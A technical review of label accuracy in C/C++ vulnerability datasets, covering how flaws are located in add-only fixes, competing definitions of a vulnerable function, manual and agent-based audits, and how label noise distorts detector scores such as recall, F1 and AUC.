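CVE-2017-6435 is a flaw of this kind in libplist, a library that reads Apple's property-list files. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2017-6435* (2017), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a specially made file could corrupt the program's memory. The function parse_string_node requests memory for a piece of text, then copies the text there with the standard function memcpy. If the request fails, the program gets a null pointer and the copy goes to an invalid address. Bassen's patch, *Make sure to bail out if malloc() fails in parse_string_node()* (2017),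 adds five lines that test the pointer and stop if it is null, and deletes no lines.

Ouchebara and Dupont designed VulSpot to give such flaws a location. Their program works in four steps:

1. Split the old and new versions of the function into statements and match them up, ignoring whitespace.
2. Collect neighbouring statements that the fix inserted into groups.
3. For each group, search the old version for a statement connected to the new code through a variable. The most reliable connections follow known patterns, such as a check and the operation it protects, or the release of a resource and the statement that acquired it.
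4. If no old statement shares a name with the new code, choose the next statement in the function, or the previous one if the group is at the end.

For parse_string_node, the program connects the new null check to the memcpy statement that uses the same pointer, and marks that statement as the location of the flaw.

In VulSpot, 5,194 of the 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions (33%) have a fix that only adds code. The usual method finds no line to mark in 4,248 of them and marks the wrong lines in the other 946, for instance because the new code changed the indentation of an old statement. Memory leaks and null-pointer flaws are the most affected, at 42% and 40%, so a dataset that drops functions without a marked line loses a large share of these common weaknesses.

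VulSpot's program chooses a statement as the location for 99.3% of the functions that the usual method leaves without one, but that figure doesn't measure whether the choice is correct. For 28% of these functions, the best connection is a shared name with no recognised pattern, and for 8% it is position alone. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked the rules by hand. The program can also only choose a statement in the function that the fix changed, so if a new check protects an operation inside another function, the closest it can get is the call to that function.

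### When does a function count as vulnerable?

Developers can often repair the same flaw in more than one place. In Zstandard, ZSTD_compressSequences_internal could have checked the remaining space before it called ZSTD_buildCTable. Labeling ZSTD_compressSequences_internal "vulnerable" is therefore an error under some definitions of the term but not others, and the teams that have audited these datasets define it differently.

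| Team | A "vulnerable" label is correct if | A function that calls the flawed one |
|---|---|---|
| Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | The changed lines are relevant to the reported flaw | Counts as vulnerable in doubtful cases |
| Chen and colleagues | The flaw is in this function and not spread over several | Safe |
| Risse and colleagues | The function is the source of the flaw | Safe if a check in the called function would also fix the flaw |
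| Zhang and Chen | A test run traces a real defect to the function | Safe unless the run traces the defect to it |

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi have the loosest definition of a vulnerable function. Their reviewers asked whether the edit was relevant to the report, but did not check whether anyone could exploit the function. They found callers hard to classify, accepted the doubtful labels as correct, and urged the field to agree on clearer definitions. Chen and colleagues are stricter. They treat callers as safe and reject the label of a function that contains part of a flaw if a reader could not recognise the flaw from that function's code alone.

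Risse and colleagues blame only the called function, because repairing it would also make its caller safe. By the same reasoning, one could blame the caller, since a check there would make the called function safe in that program. A practical reason to prefer the called function is that a check there protects against every caller, including ones developers write later. But this is a choice about where programmers should put checks, and it can't be determined from the code alone.

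Zhang and Chen's definition also differs in that their agent confirms a label if it finds a real defect in the function, even if this is not the flaw in the CVE, the fix doesn't remove it, or no attacker could reach it. This explains most of their disagreements with Risse and colleagues. The two teams reached opposite verdicts on 21 functions from BigVul, and in 17 of them the agent confirmed a function that Risse and colleagues had called safe. For seven of the 17, Risse and colleagues had placed the CVE's flaw in another function that the same commit changed. For the other ten, they had decided that the commit wasn't a security fix. Both teams could be right about all 17, because a function can have a defect unrelated to the CVE.

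The better definition depends on what the label is for. If a test measures whether a model can find a particular CVE, an unrelated defect in a neighbouring function shouldn't count. Zhang and Chen's definition works better for a developer who wants to know about any real defect, although some of the defects it includes may be ordinary bugs that no attacker can use.

### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

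Reviewers in all four audits could look beyond the function, at the fix or the rest of the program. Detectors are usually given only the function. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 vulnerable functions, and none could be identified as vulnerable from its body alone. They therefore argue that classifying isolated functions is the wrong task.

The missing information was usually nearby in the program. In 73 cases it was the behaviour of another function, and in 64 it was the values that callers could pass in. Nine functions depended on global variables or macros, three on the definition of a data type, and two on the system running the program. One of the nine comes from CVE-2014-8158, a set of buffer overflows in the image library JasPer. Its flawed line takes effect only if a certain macro is undefined, and a reader can't tell from the function's text whether it is.

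Functions labelled safe are just as hard to judge. Risse and colleagues took 30 from each of three datasets and tried to invent a surrounding program for each that would make it vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For example, HTTP_Clone, a function from the web cache Varnish, dereferences a null pointer in the program they wrote for it. This shows that the text of these functions doesn't guarantee their safety, but the result is weaker than it may appear, since many C functions will crash on some value that no real caller passes.

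Let *f* be the text of a function and *c* the rest of the program. The true label depends on both, so we write it as *V*(*f*, *c*), while a detector computes its answer *g*(*f*) from the text alone. Suppose *f* is vulnerable in a share *p* of the programs that contain it. The detector must give the same answer for all of them, so its error rate on *f* is at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It can always be right only if *p* is 0 or 1.

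Risse and colleagues showed that a different context could change the answer for nearly every function they examined, but they did not measure *p* in real software. If programmers rarely check the values they pass to a certain kind of function, *p* may be close to 1 for those functions, and a detector could usually be right without being able to prove it. However, that detector would rely on programmers' habits and would be wrong about programs that do check the values.

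A label can be true even if the function's text alone can't prove it. Risse and colleagues reached a verdict on 297 of their 300 functions once they had the fix commit and, where one existed, the CVE report. The text of ZSTD_buildCTable doesn't show whether the library can call it with no space left, but a run of the whole library shows that it can. The label "vulnerable" is therefore correct, and a model that could also read the function's callers would have a fair chance of working that out.

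Chen and colleagues can't have required proof from the text, though their stricter definition might seem to demand it. They accepted 60% of the DiverseVul labels they sampled, close to the 65% that Risse and colleagues accepted. They presumably counted a function as vulnerable if it contained a visibly dangerous operation, such as the TensorFlow function's division by an unchecked number.

Researchers who build static analysers, programs that look for bugs without running the code, distinguish between manifest and latent bugs. Risse and colleagues explain that a tool can report a manifest bug without any assumption about callers, while a latent bug depends on how other code uses the function. All 151 of their confirmed vulnerabilities would be latent bugs. A detector's warning about a latent bug might be useful, but a yes-or-no label cannot record that the bug depends on the caller.

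Risse and colleagues propose several other tasks. One would let a model abstain when the function alone doesn't provide enough information, but on their evidence it would then have to abstain on almost every real vulnerability. Another would let the model read the whole repository, which researchers can rebuild because BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul all include commit hashes. A third would require it to write a test case that exploits the flaw in the real program. Access to the repository would remove their main objection to judging functions in isolation, but they warn that it may not be enough to make the scores meaningful, because detectors that ignore this context already appear to do well.

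## How many of the labels are wrong?

Label accuracy is the share of functions labelled "vulnerable" that really are vulnerable, under the definition used by the team checking the labels. Published figures range from 25% to 54% for BigVul and from 24% to 80% for Devign, while PrimeVul, which has stricter labelling rules, is near 90%. Some of the spread is due to chance, because most teams read no more than 100 functions per dataset. The rest comes from the teams' different definitions and from cases hard to judge under any definition.

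### Audits by hand

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi checked labels in four datasets with different label sources. BigVul, Devign and D2A contain real-world code, and D2A takes its labels from a static analyser's warnings. Juliet is a collection of artificial test programs. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 70 random functions labelled "vulnerable" from each dataset, along with the fix commit and the report or warning behind each label, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 20% of the labels wrong in Devign, 45.7% in BigVul, 71.4% in D2A and none in Juliet.

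D2A's labels were the least accurate because its builders relied on two unreliable signals. They selected likely fix commits automatically, then labelled a function vulnerable if one of the analyser's warnings about it disappeared after the commit. Most of the commits weren't vulnerability fixes, and over 97% of the warnings were in the analyser's lowest reliability class. In BigVul, 15 of the 32 wrong labels came from commits that weren't the fix. Many of these were in Chromium, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions but is developed outside GitHub, so links from CVE records often lead to the wrong place.

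Chen and colleagues checked the labels of 50 functions from their own dataset, DiverseVul, and 50 from the pool of BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul. They judged 60% of the DiverseVul labels and 36% of the pooled labels correct. Within the pool, they judged 51.7% of the CVEfixes labels, 47.8% of the CrossVul labels and 25% of the BigVul labels correct. Later papers often repeat the 25%, but it is based on very few functions. The published percentages fit samples of 29 functions from CVEfixes, 23 from CrossVul and 32 from BigVul, so the 25% would be eight functions out of 32. These samples add up to more than 50 because some functions are in several datasets.

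Ding and colleagues used the same method but had three reviewers vote on most of the datasets, again with 50 functions from each. They judged 94% of the labels correct in the hand-labelled SVEN, 24% in Devign, and 36% in VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of function pairs taken from Devign. They checked PrimeVul's two labelling rules separately and found the labels correct for 92% of the functions chosen using the NVD's description of the flaw, and for 86% of those chosen because their commit changed no other function. Both teams were grading their own datasets, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, so an outside check of those figures is particularly useful.

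In a study by Risse and colleagues, two researchers judged 100 functions from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, spending at most 15 minutes per function. They agreed on 82% of the functions before discussion. They found 39 real vulnerabilities in the BigVul sample, 47 in the Devign sample and 65 in the DiverseVul sample, and could not decide three of the Devign cases. The causes of the wrong labels differed sharply between datasets.

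| Dataset | Wrong labels per 100 | Commit was not a security fix | Edit that supports the repair | Unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 61 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Devign | 50 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| DiverseVul | 35 | 3% | 66% | 31% |

Identifying fix commits more accurately would have removed 27 of the 50 errors in the Devign sample but only one of the 35 in the sample from DiverseVul, whose builders had started from security trackers.

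Commits chosen by keyword, without a CVE, give especially poor labels. In *CleanVul*, Li et al. (2024) collected 43,029 changed functions this way from GitHub and checked a random 487 by hand. Only 28.7% of those fixed a vulnerability. They then had a language model score each change from 0 to 4 for how clearly it repaired a flaw, and removed changes to test code. In the sample, 90.6% of the remaining changes that scored 3 or more were real fixes, as were 97.3% of those that scored 4.

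*Mono* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used language models to audit MegaVul, another dataset built from CVEs, and classified over 30% of its patches as not being security fixes. It also estimates that 16.7% of MegaVul's CVEs have patches whose cause can't be established from the source code alone. These figures come from models' assessments of patches, so they aren't comparable with the hand counts of functions. A single commit can produce many wrong labels. The fix for CVE-2018-5269 gives MegaVul 15 labelled functions, 14 of them wrong, because only one edit concerns security. The others replace ordinary assertions with the project's own kind.

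The newest dataset, VulSpot, has no measured label accuracy yet. Ouchebara and Dupont sort its labels into tiers of confidence but leave a manual audit of each tier to future work.

### How much a small sample can show

If a team reads *n* randomly chosen functions and finds that a share *p* of their labels are right, the true share for the whole dataset will usually be within about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. When half the labels are right, this margin is 14 percentage points either way for a sample of 50 and 10 points for a sample of 100. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than this formula for small samples and for shares near 100%.

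| Dataset | Auditors | Functions read | Labels correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 70 | 54.3% | 43–65% |
| BigVul | Chen and colleagues | about 32 | 25.0% | 13–42% |
| BigVul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 39.0% | 30–49% |
| Devign | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 70 | 80.0% | 69–88% |
| Devign | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24.0% | 14–37% |
| Devign | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47.0% | 38–57% |
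| DiverseVul | Chen and colleagues | 50 | 60.0% | 46–72% |
| DiverseVul | Risse and colleagues | 100 | 65.0% | 55–74% |
| CVEfixes | Chen and colleagues | about 29 | 51.7% | 34–69% |
| CrossVul | Chen and colleagues | about 23 | 47.8% | 29–67% |
| PrimeVul, NVD rule | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 92.0% | 81–97% |
| PrimeVul, one-function rule | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 86.0% | 74–93% |
| SVEN | Ding and colleagues | 50 | 94.0% | 84–98% |
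| D2A | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 70 | 28.6% | 19–40% |
| Juliet | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 70 | 100.0% | 95–100% |

The two DiverseVul results agree well. The PrimeVul intervals overlap so much that the samples can't show which of its rules is better. But none of the three Devign intervals overlap, so chance can't be the main reason those results disagree.

Papers that cite these audits tend to report a single figure. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a survey of the field's datasets, that label accuracy in widely used collections is below 60%. That is a fair summary for BigVul, but audits of DiverseVul found 60% and 65%, and the figure for Devign depends almost entirely on who audited the labels.

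### Testing the labels by running the code

All of these reviewers read code and reports without running anything. Nong and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence for a vulnerability by how much they prove. A "vulnerable" label shows only that someone made the claim. A patch shows that a developer changed some code to address a flaw, though not that every changed line mattered. An input that triggers the flaw shows that the bad behaviour can happen, at least in the environment where someone ran it. Such inputs are scarce. Nong and colleagues cite a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept (an input or program that triggers the vulnerability). They also cite a benchmark whose builders went through 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 working exploits.

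Zhang and Chen had a language-model agent produce this kind of evidence for all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. Their method, VulValidate, has six stages:

1. The agent finds the listed fix commit in the project's history, takes its parent as the vulnerable version, and rebuilds the old program in a container or virtual machine. It also compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original, in case the copy is incomplete.
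2. It studies the fix, the function's callers and the CVE record, then writes a plan. The plan states the suspected cause, the conditions an attack needs, the operation or branch that must run, and the tool that would detect the failure.
3. It attacks the old version repeatedly. If an input doesn't reach the function, the agent tries another way in. If the function runs but the suspect operation doesn't, it changes the triggering conditions. If the operation runs and nothing shows, it reconsiders the detection tool.
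4. It runs the same input on the old and the fixed version, keeping the other settings the same, and checks whether the failure comes from the labelled function or from some other part of the program.
5. It saves the code, inputs, logs and failed attempts, and repeats the experiment from those files in a clean environment.
6. It assigns one of four outcomes.

Where possible, the agent attacks the whole program through its public interface. If it can't build the program, it compiles the function separately, with its real data types, its safety checks and the functions it calls. This gives weaker evidence, because an attacker might have no way to reach the function with the same input.

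A label is "confirmed" if a test exposes a real defect and the evidence traces it to the function. "Label correction" means the agent has good evidence against the label, and the corrected dataset marks the function "safe". "Attacked but undecided" means the function ran, but the results didn't show whether the label was right. "Not successfully measured" means the agent never got a usable test, for instance because the old program wouldn't build.

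One good attack is enough to confirm a label, but a correction has to pass seven checks:

- The agent has kept a replay script, exit codes and complete logs.
- The labelled function ran.
- The input was designed to cause the suspected flaw.
- The detection tool could have seen that flaw.
- The record states what the agent tried and why it stopped.
- The agent has compared the tested code with the complete original function.
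- The disputed line or branch ran.

The agent must also use the source code to explain why the function isn't to blame, for example by showing that existing code handles the dangerous value. If this explanation or any of the seven checks is missing, the label remains undecided. The three Zstandard functions that gained only debugging messages met all these requirements.

The rule is strict because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the code's safety. The agent may have tried the wrong inputs, stopped too early or used a tool that can't detect the flaw. Its tests of BigVul entries 180307 and 180308 entered both functions but never ran the branches that the fix had changed, so a clean result was not evidence that either function was safe. Similar behavior in the old and fixed versions is also not enough to show that a label is wrong. For one DiverseVul function, the agent at first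 chose to correct the label, although the same overflow occurred in both versions. The label was right because the old function contained the flaw, even if the fix hadn't removed it.

### What the agent found

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Label correction | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
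| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

Zhang and Chen tested every function labelled vulnerable, so these shares have no sampling error, but some cases remain unresolved. If the agent's decisions are right, label accuracy for BigVul is between 40.5% and 56.6%, depending on how many of the unresolved labels are correct. For PrimeVul it is between 92.2% and 98.6%, which supports Ding and colleagues' favourable audit of their own dataset. For DiverseVul it is between 55.7% and 89.4%, a range so wide that the agent's results alone add little to the hand audits.

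A sample of 100 functions that Risse and colleagues had taken from DiverseVul suggests that the true figure for the dataset is towards the lower end of the range. The agent confirmed 59 of the sample's labels, corrected 28 and left 13 unresolved. A random sample of that size should have had about 11 corrections and 34 unresolved cases. If those 100 functions are typical of the dataset, many of the labels that the agent left unresolved elsewhere are wrong.

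The combined figure of 57.2% also counts some functions more than once, since PrimeVul includes code from the other two datasets. The 35,849 entries contain 30,980 distinct function texts, of which 15,890 (51%) have confirmed labels. Almost all the repeats (4,620 of 4,869) have confirmed labels, probably because most functions that pass PrimeVul's stricter rules are labeled correctly.

Zhang and Chen each reviewed the same random sample of 581 of the agent's decisions, 300 confirmations and 281 corrections. They examined the code, inputs and logs without seeing its decisions, then agreed on a joint verdict. They supported 545 decisions, contradicted 12 and found too little evidence to judge the other 24.

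| Dataset | Confirmations supported | Corrections supported |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 92 of 100 (92.0%) | 99 of 100 (99.0%) |
| PrimeVul | 91 of 100 (91.0%) | 75 of 81 (92.6%) |
| DiverseVul | 90 of 100 (90.0%) | 98 of 100 (98.0%) |

Each rate has sampling error. For example, a result of 90 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. In one contradicted case from PrimeVul, the program failed in a calling function before the test input reached the labelled function. Even if every unsupported confirmation were wrong, BigVul's confirmed share would fall only from 40.5% to about 37%.

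The review has limits as an independent test. The reviewers had helped write the criteria, and they judged evidence that the agent had gathered instead of investigating each function from scratch. They also didn't review the undecided cases. Each of the agent's decisions came from a single run of one model, so no one knows how often a second run would give a different answer.

The audit cost about $60,000, or $1.67 per function, and each function took roughly 20 minutes of agent time. Risse and colleagues needed half an hour per function, and at that rate reading all 35,849 by hand would take nearly 18,000 hours.

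### Why audits of the same dataset disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between auditors with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two auditors agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Zhang and Chen calculated it across all functions for which two audits had both produced a decision.

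| Dataset | Auditors compared | Functions | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Risse and colleagues; Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 70 | 77.1% | 48.9% | 0.55 |
| BigVul | Agent; Risse and colleagues | 92 | 77.2% | 49.5% | 0.55 |
| BigVul | Agent; Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 63 | 68.2% | 50.1% | 0.36 |
| DiverseVul | Agent; Risse and colleagues | 87 | 78.2% | 55.9% | 0.50 |

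The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on BigVul as closely as the two human teams agreed with each other. It could therefore stand in for one of those teams about as well as the other team could. But this level of agreement, a kappa of 0.55, still means different verdicts on nearly one function in four.

All 70 BigVul functions that Croft, Babar and Kholoosi read are among the 100 that Risse and colleagues read, so the choice of functions explains little of the gap between the shares of labels they judged correct, 54.3% and 39% respectively. The published agreement figures imply that the teams disagreed on 16 of the 70, and that in 14 of these Croft, Babar and Kholoosi accepted a label that Risse and colleagues rejected. One would expect this pattern because the Croft team used a more lenient definition and accepted doubtful labels. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi checked only "vulnerable"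 labels, contrary to Risse and colleagues' suggestion that the results differ because the earlier audit also covered functions labelled safe.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement over labels. Before discussion, the two reviewers within each team had kappas of only 0.63 and 0.64, although they were applying the same rules. The agent also rejected 11 labels that Croft, Babar and Kholoosi had accepted, and for ten of them it recorded reasons such as mass code reorganisation, whitespace changes or edits to test code. Even a lenient definition should exclude a whitespace change, so some of these are probably human mistakes.

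The agent is lenient in a different way, since it also accepts defects unrelated to the CVE. Its confirmed share for BigVul, 40.5%, is almost the same as Risse and colleagues' 39%, but the two didn't accept all the same functions. Of the 100 functions that Risse and colleagues read, the agent confirmed 48, of which they had accepted 31 and rejected 17.

For Devign, the auditors disagree mostly about which commits are related to security. Ding and colleagues judged 58% of their sample irrelevant to any vulnerability, mostly because the commits weren't security fixes. Some moved code or improved support for an operating system. Counting wrong commits and unrelated edits together, Risse and colleagues put the corresponding share at 31%, and Croft, Babar and Kholoosi put it at 16%. Without a CVE record, a reviewer often has only the commit message and the code, and may have to guess whether a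 memory bug was also a security problem.

Ding and colleagues also rejected labels that the Croft team would accept. One was the label on FFmpeg's wma_decode_init, which only calls the vulnerable function, init_vlc. Another 18% of their Devign sample contained only part of a flaw, and they counted those labels as wrong too.

### Functions with both labels

Some errors can be found without judging whether the code is secure, because the same function appears with both labels. Zhang and Chen combined BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, removed comments and ignored differences in spacing, and found 25,807 distinct functions labelled "vulnerable". Of these, 2,707 (10.49%) also appeared labelled "safe". Most of the conflicts, 2,210, were between datasets, so merging the datasets to get more training data also adds contradictory examples.

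Croft, Babar and Kholoosi traced how such conflicts arise within a single dataset. BigVul labels a function "safe" when an early fix leaves it unchanged. If someone later reports a flaw that was already in the function, a second fix gives the same text the label "vulnerable". Devign's builders sometimes recognised a fix on one branch of a project but treated the same change on another branch as an ordinary commit. Zhang and Chen's count ignores spacing, so a commit that changes only the whitespace in a function can also produce a conflict, because the versions before and after it are treated as identical.

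Identical code can also have opposite labels that are both correct, as in the Juliet dataset. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi checked 70 of Juliet's labels and found them all correct, yet a quarter of the dataset's entries have an exact copy with the opposite label. Many of these duplicates are small helper functions that write to memory without a check. They cause harm only if the test program passes them a bad value, and Juliet includes them in both its vulnerable and its safe programs.

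The conflicts in BigVul are more worrying because they reveal errors among the "safe" labels, which none of these audits sampled. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found contradictions in only about 0.1% of the dataset's entries, but a contradiction appears only after someone has discovered and reported the hidden flaw. They cite an earlier study by Croft and colleagues that found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as recorded ones in its data. Zhang and Chen used their test results to settle the conflicts they could and removed the rest, but nearly all of the 521,701 functions labelled safe in their corrected release still have their original, untested labels.

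## When does label noise raise a score, and when does it lower it?

Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score. The effect depends mainly on how often the detector flags the mislabeled functions, and it can be calculated from a table of counts.

### The effect on recall and false positives

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Share of functions labelled vulnerable that are vulnerable (the label accuracy) |
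| *b* | Share of functions labelled safe that are vulnerable |
| *s* | The detector's true recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flags |
| *f* | Its true false positive rate, the share of safe functions it flags |

Suppose first that the detector's answers have nothing to do with the label errors. Among the functions labelled vulnerable, a share *a* are vulnerable and the detector flags them at rate *s*. The other 1 − *a* are safe and it flags them at rate *f*. The same reasoning applies to the functions labelled safe, so:

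- measured recall = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*
- measured false positive rate = *b*·*s* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derive the same two equations in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* for data in which some examples are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. In their example, a laboratory test that finds a protein has some function is usually conclusive, but a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the function is absent. Similarly, a "safe" label in a vulnerability dataset doesn't prove that the code has no vulnerability.

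Real detectors may treat mislabelled functions differently from other safe ones. Let *g* be the rate at which a detector flags safe functions labelled "vulnerable", and let *f* now be the rate for correctly labelled safe functions. Measured recall becomes *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*g*. If *g* equals *f*, the label errors are independent of the detector's answers. If *g* is well above *f*, the detector is responding to something the mislabelled functions have in common, and the label errors are learnable.

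### Two detectors on the same test set

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 functions, 500 are labelled "vulnerable", and half of those labels are wrong. We assume for now that every "safe" label is correct (*b* = 0). Detectors A and B both have *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02. They differ only on the mislabelled functions, where A has *g* = 0.02 and B has *g* = 0.8.

| Functions | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
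|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, labelled vulnerable | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Safe, labelled vulnerable | 250 | 5 | 200 |
| Safe, labelled safe | 9,500 | 190 | 190 |

The stored labels count the first two rows as vulnerable. In truth only the first row is.

| | A, measured | A, true | B, measured | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 41% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 52% | 51% | 68% | 34% |
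| F1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

A is the better detector because it finds as many vulnerabilities as B with half as many false alarms. But label noise lowers A's F1 and raises B's, which ranks B above A. Even a perfect detector would score lower than B on this test. It would flag exactly the 250 vulnerable functions, giving a measured recall of 50%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

Spam filtering has had a similar problem. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when the filters were trained on those labels. A filter's measured error rate then depends more on the users' mistakes than on its own.

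When *b* = 0, noise raises F1 if *g* is more than half the detector's true F1. This is because F1 equals 2 × hits ÷ (flags + functions labelled vulnerable), and each wrong "vulnerable" label adds one to the bottom of this fraction and, if the detector flags the function, two to the top. For a detector with the same *s* and *f* as A and B, the break-even point is *g* = 0.28, so it could leave most of the mislabelled functions unflagged and still get too high a score. Noise inflates recall only if *g* exceeds *s*. It can't lower precision in this case, because the wrong labels turn some false alarms into hits and never do the reverse.

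A small tendency to repeat label errors isn't enough to inflate F1. At *g* = 0.1, five times A's rate, the measured F1 would be 0.49 and the true F1 would be 0.60. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* makes the same point about medical tests. When a new test and the reference test tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but this doesn't necessarily make the new test look better than it is.

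Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, uses a simulation to show that label noise can raise or lower a score. The simulation has 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The classifier is correct on 80% of each class, and the reference labels are correct on 90%. In one version, the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors. In the other, the classifier repeats every label error. The F1 values here are calculated from Foody's published counts.

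| | Correct labels | Independent label errors | Label errors the classifier repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Independent errors lower recall and F1 here but slightly raise precision. Negatives far outnumber positives, so a 10% error rate mislabels 90 negatives as positive but only 10 positives as negative.

### Would a different measure help?

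Some papers on vulnerability detection report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Foody tested the claim that a high MCC always means good performance on both classes. A classifier no better than a coin toss got an MCC of up to 0.65 when 30% of the labels were wrong and it repeated those errors. When the classifier's errors were independent of the label errors and positive cases were very rare, a classifier that was right 80% of the time scored close to zero.

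Independent errors do leave one comparison intact. Subtracting the two equations for the independent case gives

measured recall − measured false positive rate = (*a* − *b*)(*s* − *f*)

so noise shrinks this gap by the same factor for every detector and can't change which detector has the larger one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) credits Menon and colleagues with a related result about balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. Of all the measures that depend only on those two rates, it is the only one for which the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean labels, whatever the amount of noise or the balance of the classes.

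By contrast, label noise can change which of two detectors has the higher F1. On the same 10,000 functions, a cautious detector with *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.005 has a true F1 of 0.59, and one that flags more functions, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, has 0.47. With fully independent label errors, their measured scores are 0.37 and 0.39, so the order reverses although neither detector has learned anything from the noise. This happens because wrong "vulnerable" labels make vulnerabilities look twice as common as they are, and false alarms lower F1 less when vulnerabilities are common.

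The area under the ROC curve (AUC) behaves like the gap. It is the probability that a detector gives a random vulnerable function a higher score than a random safe one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Jain and colleagues show that independent errors pull it towards 0.5:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)(true AUC − 0.5)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.70. None of these measures is reliable if the errors are learnable, because *g* differs between detectors.

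### Vulnerabilities with a safe label

So far every "safe" label has been correct. Suppose instead that 1% of the 9,500 functions labelled safe contain a real vulnerability that the dataset doesn't record (*b* = 0.01). Detector A flags 76 of these 95 functions, which all count as false alarms under the labels. It also flags 188 of the 9,405 functions that are actually safe. Its measured precision is 205 ÷ 469, or 44%, while its true precision is 276 ÷ 469, or 59%.

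The 95 functions matter this much because functions labelled safe outnumber those labelled vulnerable by 19 to 1. In general, noise lowers measured precision if the detector flags more unlisted vulnerabilities than safe functions mislabelled as vulnerable. A flags 76 of the former and 5 of the latter.

One per cent is a plausible value for *b*. In *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, Croft, Babar and Chen (2022) examined 22 Firefox releases and found 443 reported vulnerabilities and 1,815 that were silent or became known only later. If each of the 1,815 was in a different one of the 211,658 files they counted, *b* would be about 0.9% for files.

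*Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (2015) trained a model to predict which proteins interact, using negative examples that included some real interactions. Correcting only the test labels raised measured precision at every level of recall. The results were about as good as when both the training and test labels were correct from the start, so the noise had distorted the measurement far more than it had harmed the model.

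Unlisted vulnerabilities can also make recall look too high if they are harder to find than the listed ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test never raises a false alarm but finds only half of the patients who have the disease. A new test finds 80% of all patients with the disease. If the two tests tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test's measured recall, which counts only the patients the reference test found, is 96%. This implies that the new test finds only 64% of the patients the reference test missed.

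A detector trained on reported vulnerabilities may also be worse at finding unreported ones. When Croft and Chen's team trained a model on the Firefox vulnerabilities known at the time, it missed many of those that emerged over the next two years. The formulas above use a single *s* for all vulnerable functions, so they would overstate such a detector's true recall.

### Why a detector might repeat the errors

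Croft, Babar and Chen distinguish random label noise from noise that depends on the code, and argue that the second kind is more realistic. The standard labelling rule almost guarantees it, because developers don't choose at random which functions to change in a fix commit. A detector trained on such data learns to recognise patched code, because that is what the labels mark. If the test set comes from the same source, the detector can reproduce the wrong labels there too.

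There is strong evidence that this happens on BigVul. If label errors were independent, even a detector that found every real vulnerability would have a measured recall of only *a* + (1 − *a*)·*f*. Zhang and Chen's audit puts *a* for BigVul at no more than 0.566, and the detector LineVul has a false positive rate of about 0.5% there, so its measured recall could be at most about 57%. LineVul's measured recall was 81%, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the mislabelled functions, assuming that the test portion has the same label accuracy as the whole dataset. Its measured AUC, 0.96, is also far above the 0.78 that a perfect detector would get with independent errors. When Zhang and Chen corrected the labels, LineVul's precision fell by about half but its recall hardly changed, which suggests that *g* is close to *s*.

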